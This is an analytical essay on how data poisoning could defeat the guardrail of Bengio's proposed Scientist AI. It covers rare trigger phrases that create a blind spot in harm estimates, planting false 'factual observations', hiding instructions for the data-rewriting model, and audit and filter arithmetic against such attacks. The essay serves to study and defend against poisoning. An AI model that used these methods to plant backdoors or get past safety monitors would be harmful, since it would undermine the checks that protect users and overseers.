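The guardrail withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1, and an attacker has an untrusted agent propose a dangerous action in a message that contains the trigger. The probabilities below are invented.

| Posterior | Harm if blocked | Harm if allowed | Rise in log-odds | Decision |
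|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.1% | 30% | 6.1 | Block |
| Poisoned | 0.1% | 0.12% | 0.2 | Allow |

The safety analysis's definition of "dangerous" also uses *P*<sub>*n*</sub>, the posterior from the actual dataset. If that posterior is poisoned, the added risk of this action under it is 0.2, and a Predictor that allows the action may count as safe. The theorem remains true, and *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub> may be very small, but the bound no longer covers the Predictor's failure to block this action.

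The theorem therefore cannot be used to detect poison in its own target. Bengio and colleagues make the same point more generally when they judge safety relative to the posterior rather than the truth, and treat as a separate question whether the data contain enough information to recognize the relevant hazards. They also assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total added risk within the limit. A poisoned posterior can appear to meet this assumption when the risk is estimated from that same posterior, so whoever checks the assumption needs evidence about harm from outside the corpus.

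Their appendix on the neutrality of the prior offers a partial defence. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* raises the concern that training on human data brings back an AI that can play a malicious character. The appendix replies that a posterior can include a model of a malicious agent without being one. If the best explanation of the data involved such an agent, the posterior would predict the harm the agent causes, and the guardrail would become more cautious. An auditor could also find the agent by asking the Predictor for its explanation of the data.

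This works against poison if the posterior gives substantial probability to the hypothesis that somebody planted the documents. The trigger would then be a warning sign, and the attack would backfire. It fails if the posterior favors the hypothesis that the documents are honest evidence that certain actions are harmless. That hypothesis includes no malicious agent, and the low estimate of harm would follow correctly from the data.

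In the appendix, Bengio and colleagues also consider a malicious process hidden in the network's parameters that gives plausible explanations but underestimates harm at critical moments. They classify this as a departure from the posterior, which *J* penalizes and the bound is meant to make unlikely. That answer is reasonable for a clean corpus, but if the corpus is poisoned, the same underestimates may be part of the posterior, in which case *J* would not penalize them.

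### Rare triggers and likely queries

Even if the posterior were clean, the Predictor could still answer wrongly when a rare trigger appears, because the accuracy guarantee is about likely queries. Bengio and colleagues assume that, as training continues, the Predictor's answers come within a shrinking margin of the posterior on nearly all queries, weighted by how often each occurs in deployment. If a phrase occurs in one query in ten million, a Predictor could be wrong every time the phrase appears and still be accurate on 99.99999% of queries.

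They acknowledge that a Predictor with finite training may be overconfident on some rare queries. They compare this to a well-established scientific theory failing in an experiment under conditions nobody had tested, and recommend wide margins where safety is at stake.

Rarity gives some protection against chance errors, since few users will encounter them. But an attacker who knows the trigger phrase can use it as often as they like. The formal definition includes the attacker's queries in the distribution over which the guarantee holds. However, nobody can test the Predictor on that distribution before deployment without knowing the phrase, and Bengio and colleagues leave adversarial queries outside their analysis.

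They do require training to give questions about harm a minimum share of its weight, but this does not ensure that training covers the attacker's phrase. Suppose the share is 1%, and one in a million of these questions contains the phrase. Questions with the phrase then have 10<sup>−8</sup> of the total weight. An error that added 5 nats to the loss on each of them would raise the average loss by 5 × 10<sup>−8</sup> nats, about as much as the gibberish backdoor in the earlier example.

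Poison could therefore work in a second way. An ideal reasoner might recognize 250 planted documents as an attack and give them no weight, so the posterior would not change. The neural network that approximates the posterior might still learn the simple association between the phrase and safety, and training might correct this slowly because the phrase is rare. The Predictor would then differ from its target, and the problem would lie in *C*<sub>bad</sub>, since the planted documents would have led training towards a dangerous rule.

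The backdoor experiments are the most direct evidence on this possibility, because they show how networks trained by gradient descent respond to a few hundred consistent examples. They don't show that a network would learn the same association if its training objective penalized that association.

### How hard it is to steer a posterior

Bengio and colleagues may be right that selecting data to steer a posterior would be difficult. Every poisoning experiment so far used ordinary language models, which predict tokens rather than whether statements are true. No Predictor of the proposed kind is available to attack. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still being built. The behaviours that a small number of documents planted in pretraining were simple triggered responses and switches, which are much simpler than a plan to bring about some outcome in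 the world.

The effect of planted records on a claim about harm also depends on the other evidence. Suppose the clean data contain 1,000 independent records that each double the odds that a certain procedure is dangerous, and an attacker adds 250 records that each double the odds that it is safe. Together, the records still multiply the odds of danger by 2<sup>750</sup>. To make the procedure look safe on balance, the attacker would need more than 1,000 records, and the number would grow with the amount of clean evidence. This calculation favors the attacker by treating the planted records as independent. If the posterior gave high probability to their having a single author, all 250 might count for little more than one.

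The attacker can avoid this competition by choosing a subject on which the rest of the corpus has almost no evidence. If only five clean records were relevant, 250 planted ones would easily outweigh them by the same arithmetic. A rare trigger gives the attacker this advantage in next-token training. The advantage is probably smaller in a posterior, because general knowledge about a dangerous action still applies when somebody mentions it with an unfamiliar phrase. The planted records would have to provide a reason why the phrase makes the action safe.

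An attacker can defeat a guardrail without the attack that Bengio and colleagues judge difficult, which is to construct data so that deploying the posterior causes a particular effect. That attack would require predicting how the posterior weighs the whole corpus, which questions people will ask and how they will act on the answers. To defeat a guardrail, the attacker only needs to create one blind spot and can then supply the trigger and the harmful action after deployment, without any coordination by the Predictor.

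Adversarial data does not have to be false either, as the deleted tails in the coin example showed. In *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, the security expert Schneier describes a fine-tuning study that builds a poisoning dataset from 90 attributes matching Hitler's biography. Each attribute is harmless and does not uniquely identify him, so an inspector who checked the entries one by one would find nothing wrong. A similar selection might not move a posterior trained on a very large corpus, because fine-tuning gives a small dataset far more influence than pretraining would.

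The closest evidence on steering conclusions comes from *Distributed Denial of Science (2026)*, which tested AI agents that do scientific research. The study placed manipulated datasets on five topics in locations where the agents would find them. It concluded that the attack is feasible, likely to succeed and able to support whatever conclusion the attacker prefers. The agents had instructions to search the study's collection of data platforms before the wider internet, and all five topics involved society as well as technology. An agent that relies on a dataset it has just retrieved is also easier to mislead than a predictor whose posterior takes everything else into account.

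Still, the experiment is relevant to Scientist AI, because Bengio and colleagues want to include scientific measurements in the training data as direct observations. A fabricated dataset that passed as real would be treated as a direct observation too. Checking where datasets come from helps, and it rules out few good ones. The provenance audit in *Distributed Denial of Science* wrongly advised against using existing datasets in three cases, a false positive rate of 2.0%.

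The judgement that steering is difficult seems plausible for an attack that has to produce a specific chain of events through the Predictor's answers. It is much less secure for an attack that only has to create a single blind spot. Researchers could test this before a full system exists. They could train a small network to approximate a known posterior, plant different numbers of records about a rare phrase, and measure the network's estimates of harm with and without the phrase. Comparing those estimates with the exact posterior would show whether the records had changed the posterior itself or only made the network's approximation worse.

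### Bengio's account of the guarantee

At the 2025 talk, an audience member asked whether an adversary could plant backdoors by manipulating how the training data is processed. Bengio answered that developers must secure the pipeline, so that text recorded as coming from a web page did come from it. He also attributed many poisoning problems to the way language models confuse data with instructions. Scientist AI would keep the two apart by writing them in different syntax.

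Separating instructions from data should help when a planted document contains a command, but it does less against a false statement that the network learns as a fact. In Hu and colleagues' experiments on software agents, such statements planted the backdoor far more effectively than sample conversations did. Confirming which website a page came from also does not show that its author was honest.

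The 2026 paper is more cautious than the talk. It says the design partly mitigates data poisoning but does not rule out attacks that systematically affect the training distribution or the system that rewrites the data. It cites the pretraining experiments by Zhang and colleagues for this.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in April 2026, Bengio said the guarantee covers an AI doing something bad of its own accord, because of implicit or uncontrolled goals, but not bad people using the AI for something bad. A planted blind spot fits neither category neatly. It serves a person's goal, as in misuse, but that person acts through the training data and may never have authorized access to the finished system.

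LawZero's announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and limits it to the risk that the Predictor itself develops hidden goals. Relying on a poisoned Predictor could still expose an operator to the attacker's agenda, even if the Predictor had no hidden goals of its own.

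### Can anyone check the assumption?

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the project's earlier papers, asks whether one can verify the conditions of such guarantees without already having what they promise. It focuses on an older theorem that bounds the probability of harm if the true theory of the world is among the theories the system considers. The note argues that, for a system working in open-ended domains, verifying that condition amounts to verifying that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is the problem the theorem was supposed to solve. It presents this as a description of the remaining work, not a refutation.

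The 2026 paper keeps a version of the condition by requiring at least one correct causal model in the class it considers. It defends this requirement by arguing that natural language, mathematics and computer code can together express any known scientific theory. This argument makes the condition more plausible but doesn't provide a way to test it.

Checking whether the data is neutral raises part of the same problem. Showing directly that a corpus doesn't lead a predictor to underestimate harm would require better estimates for comparison. Curators can avoid this circularity by tracing where documents came from, who could change them and how they entered the corpus. This indirect check doesn't require knowing the right answers, though it can still fail.

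Other critics argue that the remaining freedom lies outside the Predictor. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory (2026)* agrees that the design gives the Predictor a unique posterior, but notes that several answers can be consistent when publishing a forecast changes the outcome. A forecast of a bank run may come true because people read it, and so may a forecast of calm. The surrounding code then has to choose one of these answers, and Bengio and colleagues require it to use explicit criteria that others can audit.

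The same paper suggests that a guardrail could base its decision on the highest of a range of probabilities. This might also help against poison, although the paper does not propose it for that. Developers could train several Predictors on separate parts of the corpus and block an action if any of them gave a high estimate of harm. An attacker would then have to poison every part. However, each Predictor would have less data, and there would be more false alarms.

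*AI Safety (2026)*, an assessment from September, treats Scientist AI as one component alongside independent verification and operational controls. The verification also needs independent training data to guard against poisoning, because a second monitor trained on the same corpus could have the same blind spot.

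## What changes when training data record who said what

Contextualization, the step that rewrites the training data to record who said what, is the best reply the designers of Scientist AI have to the poisoning evidence. An ordinary language model trained on a poisoned document becomes more likely to continue text in the same way. A Predictor trained on rewritten data should learn only that somebody published such a document, which is true and may be useful to know. Whether this reply holds depends on how the rewriting handles a planted text, and on whether a neural network separates "somebody said X" from "X is true" as strictly as the theory does.

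### Two kinds of record

Bengio and colleagues require every record in the training data to be one of two kinds. A factual observation is a directly measured value, the output of an executed program, or a proven statement. Everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a named source produced certain words in a given venue on a given date. Bengio (2025), in *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI*, called an earlier version of the idea "truthified data". That version also gave verified facts and opinions different syntax.

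The rewriting program checks whether each statement in the raw text qualifies as a factual observation. If it doesn't, or if there is doubt, the program attaches the source details and notes whether the words make a claim about the world. This turns "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, into "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'", which can be true or false. In another of the paper's examples, a 2025 document from the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The record is true because the society published this, although the claim inside it is false.

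When training data record who said what, the truth of a claim becomes a latent variable, which the system has to infer because the data never show it directly. Whenever a source claims X, the system must include "X is true" among the possible reasons for the claim. A component called the Explainer proposes this and other reasons, such as that the source was mistaken, joking or trying to sell something. The Predictor estimates how probable each reason is, and training adjusts the estimates so that together they account for the records.

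Users and programs can therefore ask whether someone will make a claim or whether the claim is true. A good Predictor would give a probability near 1 that the Flat Earth Society will call the Earth flat next year, and a probability near 0 that the Earth is flat. The guardrail uses the factual syntax, which is for the second kind of question, to get the probability that an action causes harm. What people tend to say about the action should therefore affect that probability only as evidence.

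Most records will be communication acts, which leaves few direct examples of the factual syntax outside mathematics and science. Bengio and colleagues expect the latent variables to compensate. If a compound is toxic, that one fact explains warnings, accident reports and patents by people who never met, so a system that favors compact explanations should come to rely on facts about the world. They present this as a premise that researchers still have to test experimentally.

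### One poisoned document

Suppose an attacker publishes 250 web pages claiming that requests with a certain unusual phrase have passed a safety review and cannot cause harm. Because nobody else uses the phrase, a next-token predictor trained on these pages would learn to continue it with a reassurance.

The rewriting program finds no measurement, computation or proof on the page, so it produces a communication act that reads roughly: "A page at this address, dated March 2026, claimed that requests with this phrase have passed a safety review." The Predictor then has to explain why the page exists. The claim may be true, the page may be fiction, or the author may want to get harmful requests past an AI system.

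The rest of the corpus now becomes relevant, because it contains much evidence about fraud, spam and attacks on computer systems, and very little about phrases that make dangerous actions safe. An ideal reasoner can use clean text as evidence against the poison even when that text never mentions the phrase, because it can show what kind of people write pages like the poisoned ones.

Many of the behaviours in the poisoning experiments have no direct counterpart here, because the Predictor returns a probability and can't write gibberish, switch to German or issue a command. It should still represent such texts. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good Predictor would keep all the information that next-token prediction requires, and they describe how to recover next-token probabilities by querying it about a text's possible continuations. For a query about how the attacker's gibberish pages continue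 after the trigger, the correct prediction would be gibberish.

This knowledge is harmless unless someone uses the recovered probabilities to generate text. A developer who built a chatbot that way would restore the backdoor.

### Counting sources instead of documents

Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with flat-Earth pages. Each additional page would make an ordinary model worse. If the data were contextualized, each page would instead improve the Predictor's picture of the people who claim the Earth is flat, "without necessarily affecting" its own answer about the Earth's shape. That answer could still change, because testimony is evidence, and enough independent testimony should change a rational reader's mind.

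Suppose the prior odds of a claim are 1 to 1,000, and each source is twice as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. Each independent report then doubles the odds, so after *k* reports they are

2<sup>*k*</sup> ÷ 1,000.

Ten reports bring the claim to about even odds, and twenty raise the odds to about 1,000 to 1. If the Predictor identifies twenty copies as coming from one source, they count roughly as one report, which leaves the odds at 1 to 500.

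| Number of reports | Probability of the claim if the sources are independent | Probability if one recognized source wrote them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 51% | 0.2% |
| 15 | 97% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 0.2% |

A real reader would often be unsure which column applies. Let *w* be the probability, once the twenty reports are in, that they all have the same author. The probability of the claim is then

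0.002*w* + 0.999(1 − *w*).

If *w* is 90%, the claim's probability is about 10%. With this many reports, that probability nearly equals the probability that the sources are independent. Another hundred reports of the same kind would hardly raise the claim's probability, and might lower it by making the campaign more obvious, so the attacker would gain more from hiding the reports' common origin.

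The number of apparently independent sources is therefore what counts for an ideal Predictor. This helps if all 250 poisoned documents come from one website, but it helps less if the attacker plants comments on other people's pages, because the records would then show many venues and names.

In the example, the number of sources an attacker needs depends on the prior odds and the reliability of the sources, so it does not automatically grow with the corpus. Extra text on other subjects affects neither unless it teaches the Predictor something about those sources. Contextualization can therefore make each poisoned report harder to produce while leaving the required number nearly constant. The number rises if the sources are less trustworthy. If each report raised the odds by only 10%, the attacker would need 73 to reach even odds. If a source would make the claim whether or not it was true,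 no number of its reports would raise the odds.

A rare phrase can also expose the attacker, because twenty unrelated websites that all vouch for a phrase nobody else has used look like a campaign. The attacker could choose a more ordinary claim that people might make independently, but honest sources would then be more likely to discuss and contradict it.

### False records that enter as facts

In their formal definition of the posterior, Bengio and colleagues condition on every record in the dataset being true. If somebody's false claim about a chemical enters as a communication act, the claim remains open to doubt, and other evidence can outweigh it. If the same claim enters as a factual observation, its posterior probability is exactly 1, and no number of communication acts to the contrary can lower it. One false factual observation could therefore have more effect than false claims from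 twenty apparently independent sources.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting may introduce rare errors. They recommend checks that flag suspicious observations, and abstaining more often when safety is at stake. Those measures would operate outside the posterior, because its definition has no variable for whether a factual record is wrong.

Curators can easily check some factual records by rerunning a program or having a computer verify a proof. Program output is also a limited kind of fact, because a record of a program printing "this is safe" shows only that it printed those words. But curators usually can't repeat a measurement from a published table, so fabricating a measurement is probably the easiest way to plant a false fact.

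The boundary between the two kinds of record is also unsettled. LawZero's plain-language account gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement. The technical paper treats scientific theories as communication acts when people communicate them, though it lets the designers assign a factual meaning to some scientific statements. The more general the statements that can enter as facts, the more an attacker gains by passing off a false one.

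One remedy would be to record every measurement as a report, such as "this laboratory reported a reading of 21 degrees". The posterior could then assign some probability to the laboratory or the instrument being wrong. But this would leave even fewer direct examples of the factual syntax, which the design needs to keep "X is true" from coming to mean "people say X".

### Attacks on the rewriting program

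A corpus of many millions of documents is too large to rewrite by hand. A language model is the obvious candidate for the task, which requires recognizing claims, sources and jokes. That model would have to read the raw text before anything has separated data from instructions.

An attacker could hide an instruction in the page telling the rewriting model to record the page's contents as measurements. The Predictor is protected against such instructions only if the rewriting model first records the page correctly.

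The rewriting model might also contain a backdoor from its own pretraining. The backdoor would only have to change a label from "communication act" to "factual observation" when a trigger appears. Triggered responses like this are the simplest kind of behaviour in the poisoning experiments, though nobody has tested this one. An attacker would have to poison first the corpus that trains the rewriting model and later the corpus it rewrites. The second corpus might need only one poisoned document, because one false fact can be enough.

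Even without a backdoor, a low average error rate offers limited reassurance. Suppose the corpus holds 100 million documents with ten claims each, and the program wrongly labels one claim in a million as fact. The Predictor would then train on 1,000 of these errors. If they were random, they would be scattered over unrelated subjects and mostly harmless. But an attacker could test different wordings on a similar public model and publish the ones it mislabels. The error rate on those pages could be close to 100%.

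Curators could guard against this by counting only data from approved instruments, databases and proof checkers as factual, and by preventing the rewriting model from labeling anything else that way. This would fit the cautious default that Bengio and colleagues recommend. It would also concentrate the risk in the approved list, which is much easier to inspect than the open web.

### Starting from an ordinary language model

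In the final design, the Predictor starts as a randomly initialized network and trains only on contextualized data. Bengio and colleagues do allow experiments that fine-tune an ordinary pretrained model on contextualized data, to compare its safety and reasoning with those of existing systems.

That shortcut saves a great deal of computing power, but the network keeps everything it learned from raw text, including any backdoor. Contextualized fine-tuning might not remove it. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, ordinary pretraining on clean data weakened a backdoor only slowly, and the training that removed it quickly targeted the planted behaviour.

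The shortcut also weakens the argument that dangerous Predictors are rare. That argument is about randomly initialized networks, while a pretrained model has already learned to imitate people who pursue goals. Good results from such an experiment would be encouraging but would not show how a Predictor behaves when it has never trained on raw text.

### Experiments with source labels

An ideal posterior takes full account of who said what, but a neural network has to learn to do so. Research on ordinary language models shows that networks can learn this but often fail to.

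*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) reports the more favourable result. The researchers fine-tuned models in two stages, with tags that stood for two sources. In the first stage, only one source proved reliable. In the second, the models more strongly absorbed new statements that carried that source's tag. The models learned to do this from ordinary next-token training, without any built-in mechanism for judging sources.

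This is roughly what contextualization requires, and the researchers expect the effect to grow with larger models and datasets. An attacker could also use the effect to get around the defence, by publishing accurate pages under one name for a while and then relying on that reputation to plant a false claim.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that a source's apparent credibility made almost no difference to the model's belief in a false claim. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 40,000 generated documents that presented a false claim as true, mixed with the same amount of ordinary web text. The claims ranged from fairly plausible, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air, to plainly wrong, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The researchers measured belief by how far the model's answers and reasoning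 fit the false claim, including when someone challenged it.

Belief was about equally strong whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. The two studies are compatible, because the 2023 models had first been trained on data that showed which source was reliable. In the later experiment, all the documents supported the same falsehood, so fine-tuning gave the model no evidence that one institution was more reliable than another.

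Slocum and colleagues also marked the documents as false. In one version, a notice at the top said the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something untrue. In another, a longer notice also identified the false parts. In other versions, the researchers told the model to pretend the claim was true, then removed this instruction before the test.

| Change to the training data | Effect on plausible false claims | Effect on plainly false claims |
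|---|---|---|
| Notice that the document is false | Little or none | Weakened belief |
| Notice that also identifies the false parts | Little or none | Weakened belief |
| Instruction to pretend, in documents | Partly prevented belief | Prevented belief |
| Instruction to pretend, in conversations | Prevented belief | Prevented belief |

When the researchers asked the model whether the marked documents were trustworthy, it easily recognized that they were false, but this ability did little to limit what it absorbed in training. They also trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of an article about implanting false beliefs in this way, then used the method on it. It absorbed the false claims as strongly as before. This is evidence against the hope that a network will discount planted pages because its corpus describes such attacks.

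The experiments with pretending are more encouraging for contextualization. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary answers. If so, a network can keep a claim out of its ordinary answers when the training format gives it a different task, even where a warning label fails. Contextualization also changes the task, because the Predictor has to estimate whether a claim is true separately from the fact that somebody made it.

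But the design also links the two, because the same words express the claim inside a communication act and the statement whose truth the Predictor estimates. Bengio and colleagues rely on the network to use a shared representation for both, so that it can apply what it learns from testimony to questions of fact. In an imperfect network, frequent exposure to "somebody said X" might raise the probability of X without any judgement about the source. The experiments with warning labels show that something similar happens in ordinary models. It is an open question whether the latent variables would prevent it.

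The rare phrase is a hard case for this part of the design. Bengio and colleagues expect a statement to keep its intended meaning because it has to fit many paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictions across the corpus. A claim about a phrase that appears only in the poisoned documents has almost none of these to fit. The researchers want the Predictor to be uncertain or abstain in such cases, which would protect the guardrail. But a network that has learned to associate the phrase with safety might answer confidently.

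Networks also differ from the ideal in how they treat repetition. Slocum and colleagues kept the amount of training fixed and replaced most of the 40,000 documents with repeated passes over a much smaller set. This worked about as well for the more plausible claims. An ideal posterior would give little extra weight to exact copies from one source, but the network apparently responded to the number of exposures.

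A label can even make the problem harder to detect. In their standard method, the researchers put the same marker at the start of every false document and did not train the model to predict the marker. The model then brought up the false claim less often in unrelated conversations, but it still gave answers consistent with the claim when the subject came up. A tester who looked only for unprompted mentions would overestimate how well the label had worked.

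These results don't show that 250 labelled documents could mislead a Predictor. Belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, even though the false documents made up half of the training text. The experiments also used no trigger, and the model they began with already had knowledge that contradicted most of the claims. A claim about an unused phrase would contradict less of what the model had learned, so it might need fewer documents. On the other hand, fine-tuning gives a small set of documents much more influence than pretraining does.

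### No published test on a contextualized Predictor

No one appears to have published a poisoning experiment on a Predictor trained with contextualized data. Bengio and colleagues report no experiments with contextualization and leave its empirical validation to future work. Fornasiere and colleagues write that LawZero will evaluate each component at increasing scales, but they give no results. Bengio's 2025 slides on "truthified data" also contain no results.

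The technical paper proposes tests of whether the factual syntax works as intended. Testers would compare a Predictor's answers to "X is true" and "somebody said X", and check that the answers stay consistent across paraphrases, translations and contradictory statements. These tests would miss a blind spot triggered by a rare phrase, as would any test that doesn't include the phrase.

A poisoning test could keep the number of planted documents at 250 and vary how many sources they appear to come from. Researchers would train three small networks from scratch: one on raw text, one on the same text with source labels, and one on contextualized records with separate variables for truth. They would compare how much the planted phrase lowers each network's estimate of harm. If contextualization works, 250 documents from one source should have almost no effect on the third network, and any effect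 should depend on the number of apparent sources. If the estimate falls as far with one source as with fifty, the network has learned to react to the phrase itself.

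## How much adversarial text an audit would have to rule out

Until somebody runs such a test, the safety case for a Predictor depends on nobody having planted enough text in its training corpus to poison it. No audit could show that a corpus taken from the web contains no malicious documents, so an auditor needs a limit on how much malicious text is acceptable. The poisoning experiments indicate what kind of limit it should be.

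### A limit that does not grow with the corpus

An audit would have to show that fewer than a fixed number of coordinated documents remain, however large the corpus is, because the number needed to poison a model is nearly constant. Documents are coordinated if they teach the same planted behaviour. Every web corpus also contains vast numbers of false or malicious pages that are unrelated to one another, and these don't count towards the limit.

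For the gibberish backdoor, a reasonable limit is 100 poisoned documents, since Souly and colleagues found that 100 failed and 250 succeeded at every model size. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest corpus they used, at 260 billion tokens, has 260 million documents, so the limit is one in 2.6 million. Even a rule that tolerated a poison rate of only 0.001% would let in 2,600 poisoned documents, more than ten times the 250 that succeeded.

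The figure of 100 applies to one behaviour under one training recipe, and some fine-tuning attacks needed only about 20 examples. To set a limit for their own system, developers would have to plant documents in smaller training runs and raise the number until the behaviour appears. They should limit tokens as well as documents, because an attacker could fit as much text as a hundred gibberish documents into 17 documents of 10,000 tokens each.

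### Reading a random sample

The simplest audit is to read some of the corpus. If an auditor reads a random share *s* of a corpus that contains *k* poisoned documents, the chance of missing all of them is about

(1 − *s*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If an auditor reads a random fraction *s* of the corpus, the chance of missing all *k* poisoned documents is about (1 − *s*)<sup>*k*</sup>. For a 95% chance that the sample includes at least one, this has to equal 0.05, so *s* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*k*</sup>. With 250 poisoned documents, *s* is about 1.2%, or 3.1 million documents. Reading them would take one person 29 years at one minute per document and 1,800 working hours a year. With 100 poisoned documents, the auditor would have to read 3% of the corpus, or 7.7 million documents.

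The number of documents an auditor must read grows in proportion to the corpus, while the number an attacker must plant hardly grows at all. In a corpus a hundred times larger, the auditor would have to read 310 million documents to have the same chance of finding one of the 250 poisoned ones.

The calculation also assumes that readers recognize every poisoned document they read. If they recognize only half, they have to read twice as many documents. If they recognize one in a hundred, even reading the whole corpus gives only a 92% chance of noticing a poisoned document. Readers might notice gibberish after an odd string, but a page claiming that some unfamiliar kind of request has passed a safety review is probably easier to miss, because it looks like ordinary technical text.

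However, once an auditor finds a suspicious phrase in one poisoned document, a computer can search the entire corpus for it, so the sample doesn't have to contain the other 249 documents.

### Filtering everything

A filtering program can check every document, which removes the problem of sampling, but it has to catch enough of the poison without flagging too much clean text.

If an attacker plants 10,000 documents and no more than 100 may survive, the filter must catch at least 99% of them. If the attacker plants 100,000, it must catch at least 99.9%. A filter's average performance over many kinds of attack is a poor guide to its performance against a particular one, because documents from the same attacker tend to resemble one another. A filter could average 99% across 100 attackers by catching every document from 99 of them and none from the other.

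If the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of clean documents, it flags 260,000 of them. With 250 poisoned documents in the corpus, only about one in a thousand flagged documents would be poisoned. Reviewing all the flagged documents would take one person about two and a half years, which a large developer could afford.

The developer could also delete everything the filter flags. Losing 0.1% of the corpus hardly matters for an ordinary language model, but it might matter more for a Predictor. A filter for poison is likely to flag pages about fraud, hacking and data poisoning, and a Predictor would need those pages to learn why somebody might plant a false claim.

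All these figures depend on how many documents it takes to produce a harmful behaviour. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues on software agents, 2,500 documents left only a trace of the planted command after post-training, while about 500,000 had much stronger effects. The table shows how the calculations change with the number needed. The third column keeps the earlier margin, so the permitted number of survivors is two fifths of the number needed. The last column assumes that the attacker plants exactly the number needed and that the filter catches 99% of them.

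| Documents needed for harm | Documents to read for a 95% chance of meeting one | Share a filter must catch if 10,000 are planted | Poisoned share of flagged documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 3.1 million | 99% | 0.1% |
| 2,500 | 311,000 | 90% | 0.9% |
| 500,000 | 1,560 | No filter needed | 66% |

False alarms stay at about 260,000 in every row. If an attack needs 500,000 documents, one person could read a large enough sample in a week, and most of what a filter flagged would be poison. Auditing is hard only when an attack needs few documents. Nobody has measured how many it takes to produce a low estimate of harm after a trigger, the behaviour that matters most for a guardrail, so an auditor has no good reason to assume that an attack would need many.

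### How much text outsiders can place

In 2023, one cheap way into a training set was to buy expired web domains. Many image datasets consisted only of captions and links, and each user downloaded the images separately. Anyone who bought an expired domain could replace the images there for everyone who downloaded the dataset afterwards. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets they examined.

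"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" describes an attack on Wikipedia. Volunteers revert vandalism within minutes on average, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. The program that makes the snapshots visits articles in a predictable order, so an edit made just before it reaches an article stays in the snapshot even after volunteers correct the live page.

Both weaknesses have remedies that are fairly easy to carry out. The maintainers of a dataset can publish a cryptographic hash of each item, a short code that changes if anyone alters the item. Six of the ten datasets adopted such checks after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers. A hash doesn't help if the page was already malicious when the maintainers first collected it. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order, or delaying new edits until moderators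 have had time to act.

Comments on other people's pages are harder to defend against, because the attacker doesn't have to buy anything or time the attack. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. Common Crawl is a public web archive that supplies most of the text in open training corpora. The study replaced the real comments with poisoned questions and answers in stored copies of those pages, without posting anything on live websites, then processed the copies with the software behind Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus.

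Text extraction kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters for format, language and quality. The overall chance mentioned earlier, 0.13% per page, is lower mainly because it also counts pages that don't take comments. An attacker who posted only on pages that do would need about 6,300 comments for 250 to reach the corpus, although fewer than a quarter of those pages let people post without an account.

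The filters removed most of the poison but were not good at detecting it. Pages with their original comments survived at a rate of 7.2%, which the researchers did not consider significantly different from the 5.5% for poisoned pages. They also had a language model rewrite the poisoned comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but survival did not significantly improve. Whether a comment survives seems to depend mostly on the page around it.

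The paper estimates that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages, based on its survival rate and the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues. The range allows for a lower survival rate than the paper measured. The estimate counts each comment as a whole poisoned document, which favors the attacker. The comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, compared with 1,680 tokens in a gibberish document. If the number of tokens matters instead of the number of documents, the attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments and would have to try about 6.5 million pages. Nobody has tested whether 250 short comments can plant a backdoor.

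Developers' own crawlers and filters may also behave differently from the public ones, and some websites may block automated comments in ways that a stored copy doesn't show. Advertisements didn't provide a way to insert poisoned text. The researchers examined more than a million advertising slots in crawled pages and found no text from advertisers, because browsers load it separately.

Some outsiders are already trying to poison training data. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit community devoted to data poisoning that had 46,000 followers in August, seven months after its creation. The article reports one success, in which a search engine's AI summary said that Donald Trump had died of rabies, but this does not show that anyone has poisoned a pretraining corpus.

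### Defences before training

A developer has one structural advantage over an attacker, because the developer acts second. The attacker has to publish before the crawler arrives, often long before training starts, and without knowing which filters the developer will use. The developer can examine the finished corpus with newer tools, and examine it again when someone discovers a new kind of attack. Open-data projects give up part of this advantage because they publish their filters, which lets attackers test documents against them. The advantage also shrinks after training, since removing a poisoned document from the corpus doesn't remove what the model learned from it.

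Removing duplicates may not catch 250 documents with the same message. In the comment experiment, it did not affect whether comments survived, because the program compared whole documents and every comment sat on a different page. An attacker can also avoid repetition. Hu and colleagues had a language model write each poisoned document from its own combination of topic and style, with 500,000 combinations available from 10,000 topics and 50 styles. Their most effective documents also had no conversation template for a defender to search for.

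The documents still had the trigger in common. A program could look for phrases that occur a few hundred times on unrelated websites and nowhere else. New product names and technical terms also fit this pattern, so the search would produce many false alarms. But a rare-trigger attack can't easily avoid fitting it.

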